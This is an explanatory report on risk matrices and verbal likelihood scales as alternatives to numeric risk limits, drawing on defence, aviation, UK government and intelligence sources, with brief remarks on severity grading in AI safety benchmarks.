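# Risk Matrices and Verbal Likelihood Scales as Alternatives to Numeric Risk Limits

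## What risk matrices, likelihood words and numeric limits are

A risk matrix is a table that sorts hazards by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and gives each combination a rating or a colour. A verbal likelihood scale describes only the likelihood, using words such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". Safety engineers and intelligence analysts have used these tools for decades. AI developers and regulators now use them too, in places where they could use a numeric limit on risk instead.

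### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. Severity is the size of the possible consequences: deaths, injuries, financial loss, and damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of severity and the probability that the accident happens. Here, likelihood means the category on the matrix, such as "remote", and probability means the underlying number between 0 and 1.

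"Combination" doesn't specify a method, but the usual one is multiplication. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a trade-journal summary of a 2013 paper by the petroleum researchers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, defines risk as consequence times probability, which gives the expected loss, or more generally the expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills one both have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year.

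Not everyone would consider those two accidents equally bad. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sets out how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, has a separate criterion for single accidents that kill 50 people or more, because of the public concern they raise. Critics still usually test a matrix's rankings against expected harm, which is a reasonable place to start.

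### A numeric tolerance: one in a billion

A numeric tolerance is a stated number that a risk must not exceed. One of the best known is in civil aviation, where *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the safety of aircraft systems, calls a failure "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit loosens as severity falls, to about one in ten million for failures that might kill or seriously injure a few people, and to one in 100,000 for those that cause distress and perhaps injuries.

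The billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in ten million for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total hazard by hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

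10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

None of the three inputs is a precise measurement. The FAA says it keeps the result because the safety record of aircraft in service under the whole set of rules remains acceptable.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 90 million hours in thirty years. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, any one catastrophic failure would occur an average of 0.09 times in that period. This fits the FAA's accompanying verbal definition, under which nobody anticipates an extremely improbable failure during the operational life of all aircraft of the type.

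Even this numeric limit is expressed partly in words, and the FAA does not rely on the number alone. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also plots its limits on a chart with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, which is effectively a risk matrix.

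### A small matrix

Here is an invented matrix for a warehouse, with one hazard placed in it. Forklift trucks and people on foot share an aisle.

| Likelihood | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | **High: forklift aisle** |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |

A collision could kill, so the hazard goes in the right-hand column. No truck has hit anyone yet, but staff report near misses, so the manager chooses "possible" and the rating is High. Suppose the company accepts Low ratings, reduces Medium ones where it can and does not accept High ones. The acceptance boundary is then the line between the ratings it accepts and those that require action. If the manager puts up a barrier and then judges a collision "unlikely", the rating drops to Medium, although nobody has estimated a probability at either step.

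Most real matrices are larger. JPT reports that the most common size in the oil and gas industry is five rows by five columns, with green cells for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and reduce if possible, and red for unacceptable risks. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories and five likelihood levels, plus a sixth level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. It defines any accident that could cause a death as "catastrophic", so the forklift aisle would be rated "Serious" if the assessors called a collision "remote" and "High" if they called it "occasional".

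### Words, scores and measurements

The manager's "possible" is a qualitative estimate. NIST, the US standards institute, uses that term for assessments based on non-numerical categories or levels. A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions also hold outside the assessment. For example, a yearly probability of 0.02 is twice 0.01 in a warehouse, a hospital or an insurance office. A semi-quantitative assessment falls between the two. It uses bins, scales or representative numbers that have meaning only within the scheme, such as the 2 a company might give the forklift aisle if it numbered its likelihood rows 1 to 3.

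*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains this with a distinction between types of scale taken from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only an order. School grades are ordinal, and so are finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. A ratio scale also has meaningful differences between values and a true zero, so sums, products and statements like "twice as much" make sense. Weight, distance and probability are all on ratio scales. Sorting a probability into a category therefore loses information, and numbering the category does not restore it. Krisper points out that nobody would think of multiplying the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplying 3 by 2 seems natural once those digits stand for the words.

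Krisper goes further and holds that such scores have no real connection to the world, but this is too strong for schemes that tie scores to numeric ranges, since those scores refer to actual quantities, if coarsely. *Semi-quantitative risk characterization*, a chapter of guidance on microbes in food from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), attaches a range to every label, so that a "low" probability is one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year.

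### Where the two tools come from

The US military issued the first version of its system safety standard in July 1969. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), defined four severity categories, from "catastrophic" to "negligible", and gave an example scale of six likelihood levels, from "frequent" to "impossible". Severity and likelihood are the two axes of a risk matrix, and the 2012 edition includes a full one. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, lists an amendment from September 2023. The formal use of likelihood words came separately, from US intelligence estimates. Analysts had to tell policymakers how likely an invasion was when they had few comparable cases to count. Sherman Kent, the CIA official who oversaw the estimates, argued in a 1964 essay for tying the analysts' words to numerical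 odds.

### Why people choose them over numbers

The most common reason is a lack of data. A new design has no record of failures, and in 1977 the Department of Defense accepted that a quantitative probability is "generally not possible early in the design process". It thought severity alone would usually be enough at that stage, because the aim was to eliminate the hazard through design. The 2012 edition states that representative data on how often something happens are generally better than verbal categories, but that relying on the categories is "necessary and appropriate" where such data do not exist.

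The FAA also accepts that some risks can't be quantified, even though aviation has a one-in-a-billion limit. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine how likely one is. It also does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. It is therefore somewhat understandable when people in younger fields don't put numbers on all their risks.

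A second worry is false precision. A figure such as 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ looks like a measurement even when half of its inputs are guesses. The FAA partly shares this worry, and warns that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. It wants numbers to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. But it kept the numeric limit and allowed for the imprecision by drawing the limit as a wide line, writing "on the order of" and asking for conservative calculations. By itself, the worry about false precision is at least as good a reason to give a range as to give a word.

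Speed matters as well. Scoring takes less mathematics and less data than a full model, so a team can cover many more risks in one exercise, and FAO values the "aerial view" this gives to whoever has to divide up a budget. (The saving has limits. FAO still expects all the data collection that a qualitative assessment needs.)

Filling in a risk matrix can also get people to discuss the risks. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that in many cases the matrix is a prompt that helps risk managers think through what might happen and what they could do about it. In the oil industry, the operator, its partners and its service companies often fill it in together in one meeting. This benefit is plausible and would remain even if every rating in the matrix were somewhat wrong.

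Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that risk matrices improve risk management decisions and, according to JPT, found none. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that matrices did not always convey risk information better than plain text, which casts doubt on the claim that a matrix communicates well "at a glance".

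### Four tests for a substitute

None of these reasons settles whether a matrix or a list of words can replace a numeric limit. A substitute has to serve the same purposes as a limit, and those purposes give us four tests.

The scale has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Suppose a company tolerates a yearly probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and its category "unlikely" runs from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. The limit falls inside the category, so even a careful rating of "unlikely" cannot show whether a hazard is above or below it. Real numeric limits aren't perfectly sharp either, and the FAA will treat a result of three in a billion as close enough to a limit of one in a billion. But that factor of three is much narrower than the factor of 100 in this example.

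A risk matrix also has to rank risks correctly, so that a risk with more expected harm never gets a lower rating than a risk with less. This is perhaps unnecessary for someone who only wants to know which risks to accept, but in practice people also use the matrix to decide which hazards get money and attention first, and a wrong order does damage there. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, whose critique Krisper builds on, argued that a matrix can rank risks worse than random.

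Different people need to interpret a scale the same way. A probability of one in 10,000 is the same number for the engineer who calculates it and the official who approves it, but people can interpret words differently. FAO cites several studies in which even professionals familiar with probability did not interpret phrases such as "likely" consistently. The severity of an outcome can also affect which word people choose. FAO gives the example that people might call a 5% chance of diarrhoea "low" and a 10% chance of death "high", although the second probability is only double the first.

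Finally, somebody has to be able to check the scale against what happened. HSE puts the upper limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk because society as a whole benefits from the activity. It prints actual death rates next to these limits. In 1999/2000 the rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, both less than a tenth of the workers' limit. Anyone can make this comparison, and it could have shown that an industry exceeded the limit. It is imperfect, though, because the limit protects each individual and an industry average can hide a small group in much greater danger.

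Very small numbers are harder to check. The invented fleet of a thousand aircraft would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so a clean record would be little evidence of whether the failure rate is one in a billion or ten times that. An early failure, however, would be strong evidence against the estimate. A likelihood word with no defined range can't be checked even in this limited way. If a manager rates twenty hazards "unlikely" and three of them cause accidents within the year, nobody can tell whether the ratings were wrong until someone specifies how often "unlikely" hazards should cause accidents.

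## Defining the severity and likelihood categories

Anyone who builds a risk matrix has to decide where each category begins and ends. These limits determine which risks people can distinguish using the matrix, and those who fill it in later can do little to correct badly chosen limits.

### Two official sets of categories

The Department of Defense sorts accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it could have any one of the results in that category's row.

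| Severity | People | Financial loss | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant, irreversible damage |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant, reversible damage |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate, reversible damage |
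| Negligible | Injury or illness with no lost working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal damage |

For likelihood, it describes each level in words and adds example probabilities in an appendix, which is guidance and not a requirement.

| Likelihood | Over the life of one item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
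| Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Under 1 in a million |

No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard to the sixth level, "eliminated".

The probabilities in the second table needn't cover the whole life of the item. They can apply to one mission, say, or one year, which is how something that "will occur several times" can have a probability of at most 1 in 10. If an item flies 300 missions in its life, a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per mission means 3 to 30 accidents, which fits "several times" reasonably well. If it flies only ten missions, the same range means 0.1 to 1 accident, which is too few to fit.

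The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks facing the country, expresses likelihood in percentages. Sutherland and colleagues took the 2017 edition as their model. Its likelihood bands were under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25% and over 25%. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks and scenarios. The matrix in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows the same bands.

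The register also scores impact from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these example thresholds:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

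The casualty ranges overlap slightly, so an event with 17 casualties fits both score 1 and score 2. This mistake probably matters little in practice, but it is easy to avoid.

The names of the bands have changed more than their percentage limits. The UK Government's 2023 edition matched the 5 to 25% band with the intelligence term "highly unlikely", while the 2026 guide labels the same band "High". Both labels are defensible, since a 10% chance is low for most events but high for a pandemic, so readers need the percentages to interpret them.

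### How many categories, and how wide

The main trade-off in choosing the number of categories is between detail and ease of use. A scale with few levels is easier to apply, as Krisper notes, while one with many starts to look continuous. An odd number gives assessors a neutral middle option, and an even number forces them to lean one way. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so Krisper suggests it can make sense to add a level beyond the most extreme one assessors are meant to use.

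According to JPT, there is no scientific method for designing the ranges of the severity and likelihood categories, and many practitioners take them from their company's best-practice document. Oil companies use matrices ranging from 3×3 to 8×8. These are usually square, although there is no technical reason for this, according to JPT.

A likelihood scale that covers probabilities from one in a billion to 1 spans nine factors of ten, so it needs nine categories if each is to span a factor of ten. With only five, each would have to span a factor of about 63.

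This assumes that the categories multiply, so that each limit is a fixed multiple of the one before. The alternative is equal widths, such as 0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on. Equal widths are easier to understand, but they work badly for rare events because a 0.1% chance and a 19% chance end up in the same category. In its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the Cabinet Office, the department behind the register, explains that all the register's risks are relatively unlikely, which is why the top band starts as low as 25%. Equal bands would put most of them at the bottom. The register therefore multiplies by five at each step: 0.2, 1, 5, 25. (The next limit would be 125%, so the top band is slightly narrower than the pattern requires.)

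People often misread logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic ones. Numbering a risk matrix's categories 1 to 5 can make this worse, because a 4 looks like twice a 2 when it is about 25 times as likely on the register's likelihood scale.

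Sutherland and colleagues found that members of the British public compared risks better when the categories were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Drawing the cells larger towards the severe and likely corner also seemed to help, though less. The Cabinet Office drew its 2023 matrix this way, but the 2026 guide still numbers the categories 1 to 5. The new labels cost nothing, so it's hard to see a good reason not to use them.

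### The unit of exposure

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, which is the period or amount of activity it covers. The FAA's limits are per flight hour. The Department of Defense leaves the choice open, and the options it lists include the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service.

The choice can change the rating completely. Suppose a failure that could kill someone has a probability of 5 in 10 million per flight hour, and the aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for thirty years. Here is how that one failure comes out with the Department of Defense's example probabilities and its matrix:

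| Unit of exposure | Probability | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 0.0000005 | Improbable | Medium |
| One year | 0.0015 | Occasional | High |
| Thirty-year life | About 0.044 | Probable | High |

The aircraft is equally dangerous in all three rows. In a fleet of 1,000, the failure would happen about 45 times in thirty years, whatever the rating. The Department of Defense requires each programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, and it advises defining the size of the fleet. A careful reader can then spot the problem, but two programmes with different units still can't compare their ratings directly.

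The UK register has a milder version of this problem. It assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts such as terrorism over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. If a flood and a cyberattack each have a steady 2% chance of happening in any year, the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years, which is band 4, and the cyberattack has a 4.0% chance over two years, which is band 3. The Cabinet Office says its common 1 to 5 scale allows "like-for-like comparison" between the two kinds of risk, which slightly overstates how comparable the scores are.

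Sometimes even the type of unit is unclear. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, asks engineers to rate a driver's exposure to situations where a given fault would be dangerous. Krisper points out that they may rate this exposure by how often the situation occurs or by the share of driving time it takes up. A driver who spends five seconds on the same level crossing every day has high exposure by frequency but very low exposure by duration.

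The exposure classes are vague even if everyone measures exposure by frequency. Class 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and class 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation met eight times a year doesn't clearly fit either class, because that is arguably more than "a few" but less than monthly. It's also unclear whether "most drivers" means 51% of them or 99%.

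A lot of money can depend on the exposure class, because exposure, severity and the driver's ability to control the situation together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. This level runs from A to D and sets how demanding the development process must be. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C could halve the development effort. A manufacturer therefore has an incentive to choose the lower class, and a reviewer has little basis in the wording for objecting. Defining class 2 as "up to six times a year for the median driver" would remove most of the ambiguity, though engineers would still have to estimate the frequency.

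### Putting different harms on one scale

A severity axis usually has to cover several kinds of harm. The Department of Defense puts deaths, environmental damage and financial loss in the same table, and the UK register covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Any such scale requires judging how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

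These judgments can be quite strange. In the UK table, an impact score of 1 starts at one death or about £1 million, and a score of 5 starts just above 1,000 deaths or at about £10 billion. If the entries in a row are supposed to be equally bad, a death is equivalent to about £1 million in the smallest disasters and about £10 million in the largest, which I doubt anyone intended.

The likely cause is that the death limits multiply by about five at each step and the money limits by ten. The UK Government presents the figures only as examples, and they don't set an official price for a life, but anyone building a matrix should check whether the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death changes between levels.

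Inflation causes a similar drift by making a $10 million limit easier to reach every year, while a limit of one death stays the same. The Department of Defense raised its dollar limits in the 2012 edition.

Severity categories also need a rule for accidents that cause several kinds of harm. The Department of Defense effectively uses the worst harm, so an accident that kills someone is "catastrophic" whether or not it also destroys a $9 million aircraft. The UK's 2026 guide similarly describes the impact score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. This approach is simple and keeps averaging from hiding a serious harm, but a disaster that does serious damage in all seven dimensions may score no higher than one that does so in a single dimension.

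Krisper criticises the severity scale used in failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways a product can fail. The scale runs from 1 to 10, rising from annoyances through failures of secondary and then primary functions to failures of safety. It therefore ranks every safety failure above every loss of a primary function, however slight the injury and however expensive the breakdown.

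Someone building a risk matrix could avoid comparing different kinds of harm by giving each its own severity scale. I think this only postpones the comparison, though, because whoever divides up the safety budget will still have to weigh deaths against money.

### Range compression

Even with perfectly clear limits, every category gives different risks the same rating. When the differences are large, this is called range compression. The spread of expected harm within a cell is the spread of its likelihood category multiplied by the spread of its severity category. If each category spans a factor of 10, expected harm within the cell spans a factor of 100.

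The Department of Defense's risk matrix, for example, rates every risk in its cell for "occasional" and "critical" as "Serious". The smallest risk in that cell is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000. The largest is just under a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of just under $100,000.

The "remote" category spans a factor of 1,000 in probability, much more than its neighbours. The cell that combines it with "critical" therefore covers expected losses from $1 to $10,000. The ratings are coarser still, because several cells share each one. An "improbable" loss of $100,000 and a "frequent" loss of $90,000 are both rated "Medium", although the expected loss is under ten cents for the first and at least $9,000 for the second.

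Narrower categories reduce the spread within a cell, but cutting it from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 requires each category to span a factor of only about 3.2. That takes twice as many categories on each axis, so a 5×5 matrix becomes a 10×10 one. Categories this narrow also make sense only if assessors can estimate a probability to within a factor of three, which they often can't do for a new technology.

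Compression by a factor of 100 may be tolerable in a first screening, which only has to separate trivial hazards from those that need proper analysis. It is much harder to defend when the rating is the final basis for accepting a risk or choosing which of two hazards to fix.

### Categories with no upper limit

The calculation above works only for categories with both a lower and an upper limit. The top severity category usually has no upper limit, so the risks inside it can differ by any amount. JPT gives an oil industry example in which the top category contains all losses above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, gets the same score as a loss of $20 million, although it is 2,500 times as large.

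The same thing happens with deaths. The UK register's top category starts just above 1,000 deaths, and the Cabinet Office has described a pandemic scenario with up to 840,000.

The lowest category on a likelihood scale can group very different probabilities together. "Improbable" covers everything below one in a million, so it includes both a failure that meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit and one that exceeds it by a factor of 500.

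AI makes open-ended categories a much bigger problem, because the harms people worry about range from accidents that kill a few dozen people to human extinction. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many as 50. Covering that range would take nine severity categories if each spanned a factor of ten, or twelve if each spanned a factor of five, as in the UK register. In a matrix whose top category starts at 1,000 deaths, a precaution that turned a possible extinction into an accident with 2,000 deaths would not change the severity rating.

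The obvious fix is to add categories at the top until the worst plausible outcome has its own. Some people would also object to counting extinction as eight billion separate deaths, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. A matrix builder who agrees can give extinction its own category without saying how many times worse it is than the category below. The top of the scale is then only ordinal, so users can't calculate expected harm from it.

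The UK register classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, along with climate change. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method and doesn't place them on the matrix.

### What happens when the limits move

Nobody has a scientific way to set the limits, so it matters whether small changes to them affect the results. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested this by keeping the first category on each axis fixed and using a multiplier, n, to set where all the middle categories began and ended. They varied n and compared how the matrix ranked the same set of risks by score.

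The ranking changed with n, and JPT reports that a small change in the ranges could greatly change the priorities. An exception was ascending consequence scores, where higher numbers mean worse outcomes. Of the 30 papers surveyed, 25 used ascending scores, so the most common practice may be less sensitive to these changes than the general result suggests.

A matrix without scores can also be unstable. Under the Department of Defense's categories, a hazard with a 0.5% chance of causing a $12 million loss is "occasional" and "catastrophic", which makes its risk High. A hazard with a 0.8% chance of causing a $7 million loss is "occasional" and "critical", which makes its risk Serious.

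Changing the category limits can make the two hazards swap ratings, even though the hazards themselves stay the same. Raising the lower limit of "catastrophic" from $10 million to $15 million, and lowering the limit between "occasional" and "probable" from 1% to 0.75%, makes A "occasional" and "critical", so it drops to Serious. B becomes "probable" and "critical", so it rises to High.

The two hazards have similar expected losses, $60,000 and $56,000, so the swap in their ranking matters little here. But the new limits look just as reasonable as the old ones, and a manager who sees only the ratings can't tell that the hazards are nearly equal. Whoever builds the matrix can at least try a few plausible sets of limits on the same hazards before choosing one, and treat any ranking that depends on the choice as a tie. They should also fix the limits before anyone rates the hazards, so that people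 can't adjust them to make the ratings look right.

### Severity grades in AI safety tests

AI researchers face the same choices when they build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks for comparing models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or an AI usage policy. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative, but a few coding errors could not explain so large a gap.

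Most of the benchmarks avoid the problem by not grading severity. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Putting every failure in a single category is the most extreme form of range compression, and it means an insult can count as much as usable instructions for a weapon.

Yu and colleagues recommend that anyone who grades severity should state what the steps between levels mean. The levels might be equally spaced, each might be a multiple of the one before, or the top one might mark a catastrophic threshold. Their trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems started from the four levels of an existing clinical assessment, numbered 0 to 3. They asked experts how bad each level was and arrived at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The step from level 2 to level 3 is therefore six times as large as the step from level 0 to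 level 1, although the original numbering makes them look equal.

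## Choosing likelihood words and giving them numeric ranges

Likelihood categories have names as well as limits, but many readers of a report see only the names. Intelligence analysts learned in the 1950s that likelihood words alone can seriously mislead readers about probability. Most Western intelligence agencies now use a likelihood lexicon, an official list that ties each likelihood word to a range of probabilities.

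### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

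Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. Each gave a somewhat different figure, ranging from 20% to 80%. Kent found this more worrying than the misunderstanding with the State Department. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, so the board might have spent months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant. The vagueness probably made agreement easier, because someone who thought the chance was 20% and someone who thought it was 80% could both sign "serious possibility", though neither would have signed the other's figure.

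### Kent's table

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give likelihood words fixed meanings. They first collected eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or a reader could notice. On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and used only five levels.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
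| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent did not apply the table quite consistently. "Unlikely" was an accepted synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as about 25%. He gave the example that Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965. The difference is well within the margin, so it does little harm.

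He also reserved the word "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. Writers were never to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility", "just possible" and "distinct possibility". Reserving "possible" this way is useful in risk matrices too, because it keeps "we don't know" separate from "about even" and "low". The warehouse matrix earlier in this report breaks this rule by using "possible" for the middle likelihood category. The scale that military attachés used to grade their reports also broke it, with "possibly true" as level 3 of 5 and a sixth level for reports nobody could judge. Kent complained about that scale in 1964, and a draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, its doctrine on intelligence procedures, still had "possibly true" in the same place half a century later.

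Any lexicon also has to deal with judgments that combine two expressions of likelihood. Kent noticed that writers like to soften a judgment this way, as in "we believe it is likely". If both parts mean 75%, the literal result is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which is almost never what the writer intends. Kent would have taken the odds from "likely" and ignored "we believe".

The other problem is that a correct word can still mislead when the stakes are high. A 30% chance of something terrible is alarming, but a report that follows the table has to call it "improbable", which sounds reassuring. Kent said writers could get around this by using a few more words. One way is to add "about 30%".

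### The poets and the mathematicians

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the idea. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant the first label as mild criticism. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and wanted to keep loose phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision.

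Kent replied that such phrases let a writer hint at odds without stating them. A writer who chooses "may well" when the evidence can't support "probably" is suggesting a likelihood he couldn't defend openly. This seems right, at least for sentences that a decision depends on.

A better argument from the analysts Kent called "poets", who opposed giving likelihood words numeric ranges, was that many readers also interpret these words loosely, so careful definitions are wasted on them. Kent agreed and deplored this looseness. The objection applies to every set of defined likelihood words, and researchers have since tested it in experiments.

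At the time, the poets mostly won. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing his chart in the back of every estimate. New synonyms also kept appearing, sometimes from senior officials. General Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, introduced "we believe", and Kent asks who could have told the general that his revision was not allowed.

### Wark's survey

David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey on whether the words already had agreed meanings. He sent questionnaires to intelligence offices and to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and received answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The main part listed 41 expressions and asked people to mark a probability of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100%, or to say that no number applied. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of people answered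 within ten points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions passed. Here are three that did and two that didn't:

| Expression | Most common answer among analysts | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

More than a decade after the Yugoslav estimate, "serious possibility" still had no agreed meaning. The analysts' answers clustered around two separate values rather than scattering around one.

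Wark's standard for consensus is fairly loose. "Unlikely" met it even though a fifth of the analysts did not place the term between 10% and 30%. Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts. For "highly likely", for example, they tended to give 80%, while analysts most often chose 90%. An analyst who wrote "highly likely" would therefore have sounded somewhat less sure to a policy officer than intended.

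The 50% for "possibly" doesn't show that people use the word to mean an even chance. When someone marked several adjacent values, Wark recorded the average, so anyone who took the word to cover everything from 10% to 90%, as Kent did, would be recorded as 50%.

Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for all the probability expressions. But Wark suspected that many people who disliked the idea never returned the form, so the survey doesn't establish how many people objected to using numbers. It is better evidence about which words are safe to use, with "probably" reasonably safe and "possibly" not.

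Survey results like these can also be used to build a lexicon. Kent decided on the ranges first and expected people to learn them, while Wark wanted to define each word by what most people already took it to mean. The two methods gave nearly the same result for "probably" but not for "unlikely", where the most common survey answer was 20% and Kent's figure was 30%. Readers have less to learn with Wark's method, but few organisations seem to have followed it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that lexicons vary greatly and that only a few have been tested empirically.

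### Four official lexicons

The table compares the scales of the US intelligence agencies, the UK intelligence assessment community, NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Each row groups similar words, and a dash means the scale has no matching term.

| US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
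| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
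| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: over 0 to 5% | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, issued in 2015 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the US Intelligence Community's website, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

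The UK scale is the "probability yardstick" in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The first version came from Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s, according to a government news story.

The NATO scale is older and comes from the draft of *AJP-2.1* mentioned above. The last unrestricted edition, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), is no longer active, and NATO restricted the editions of November 2021 and May 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether the alliance still uses these ranges.

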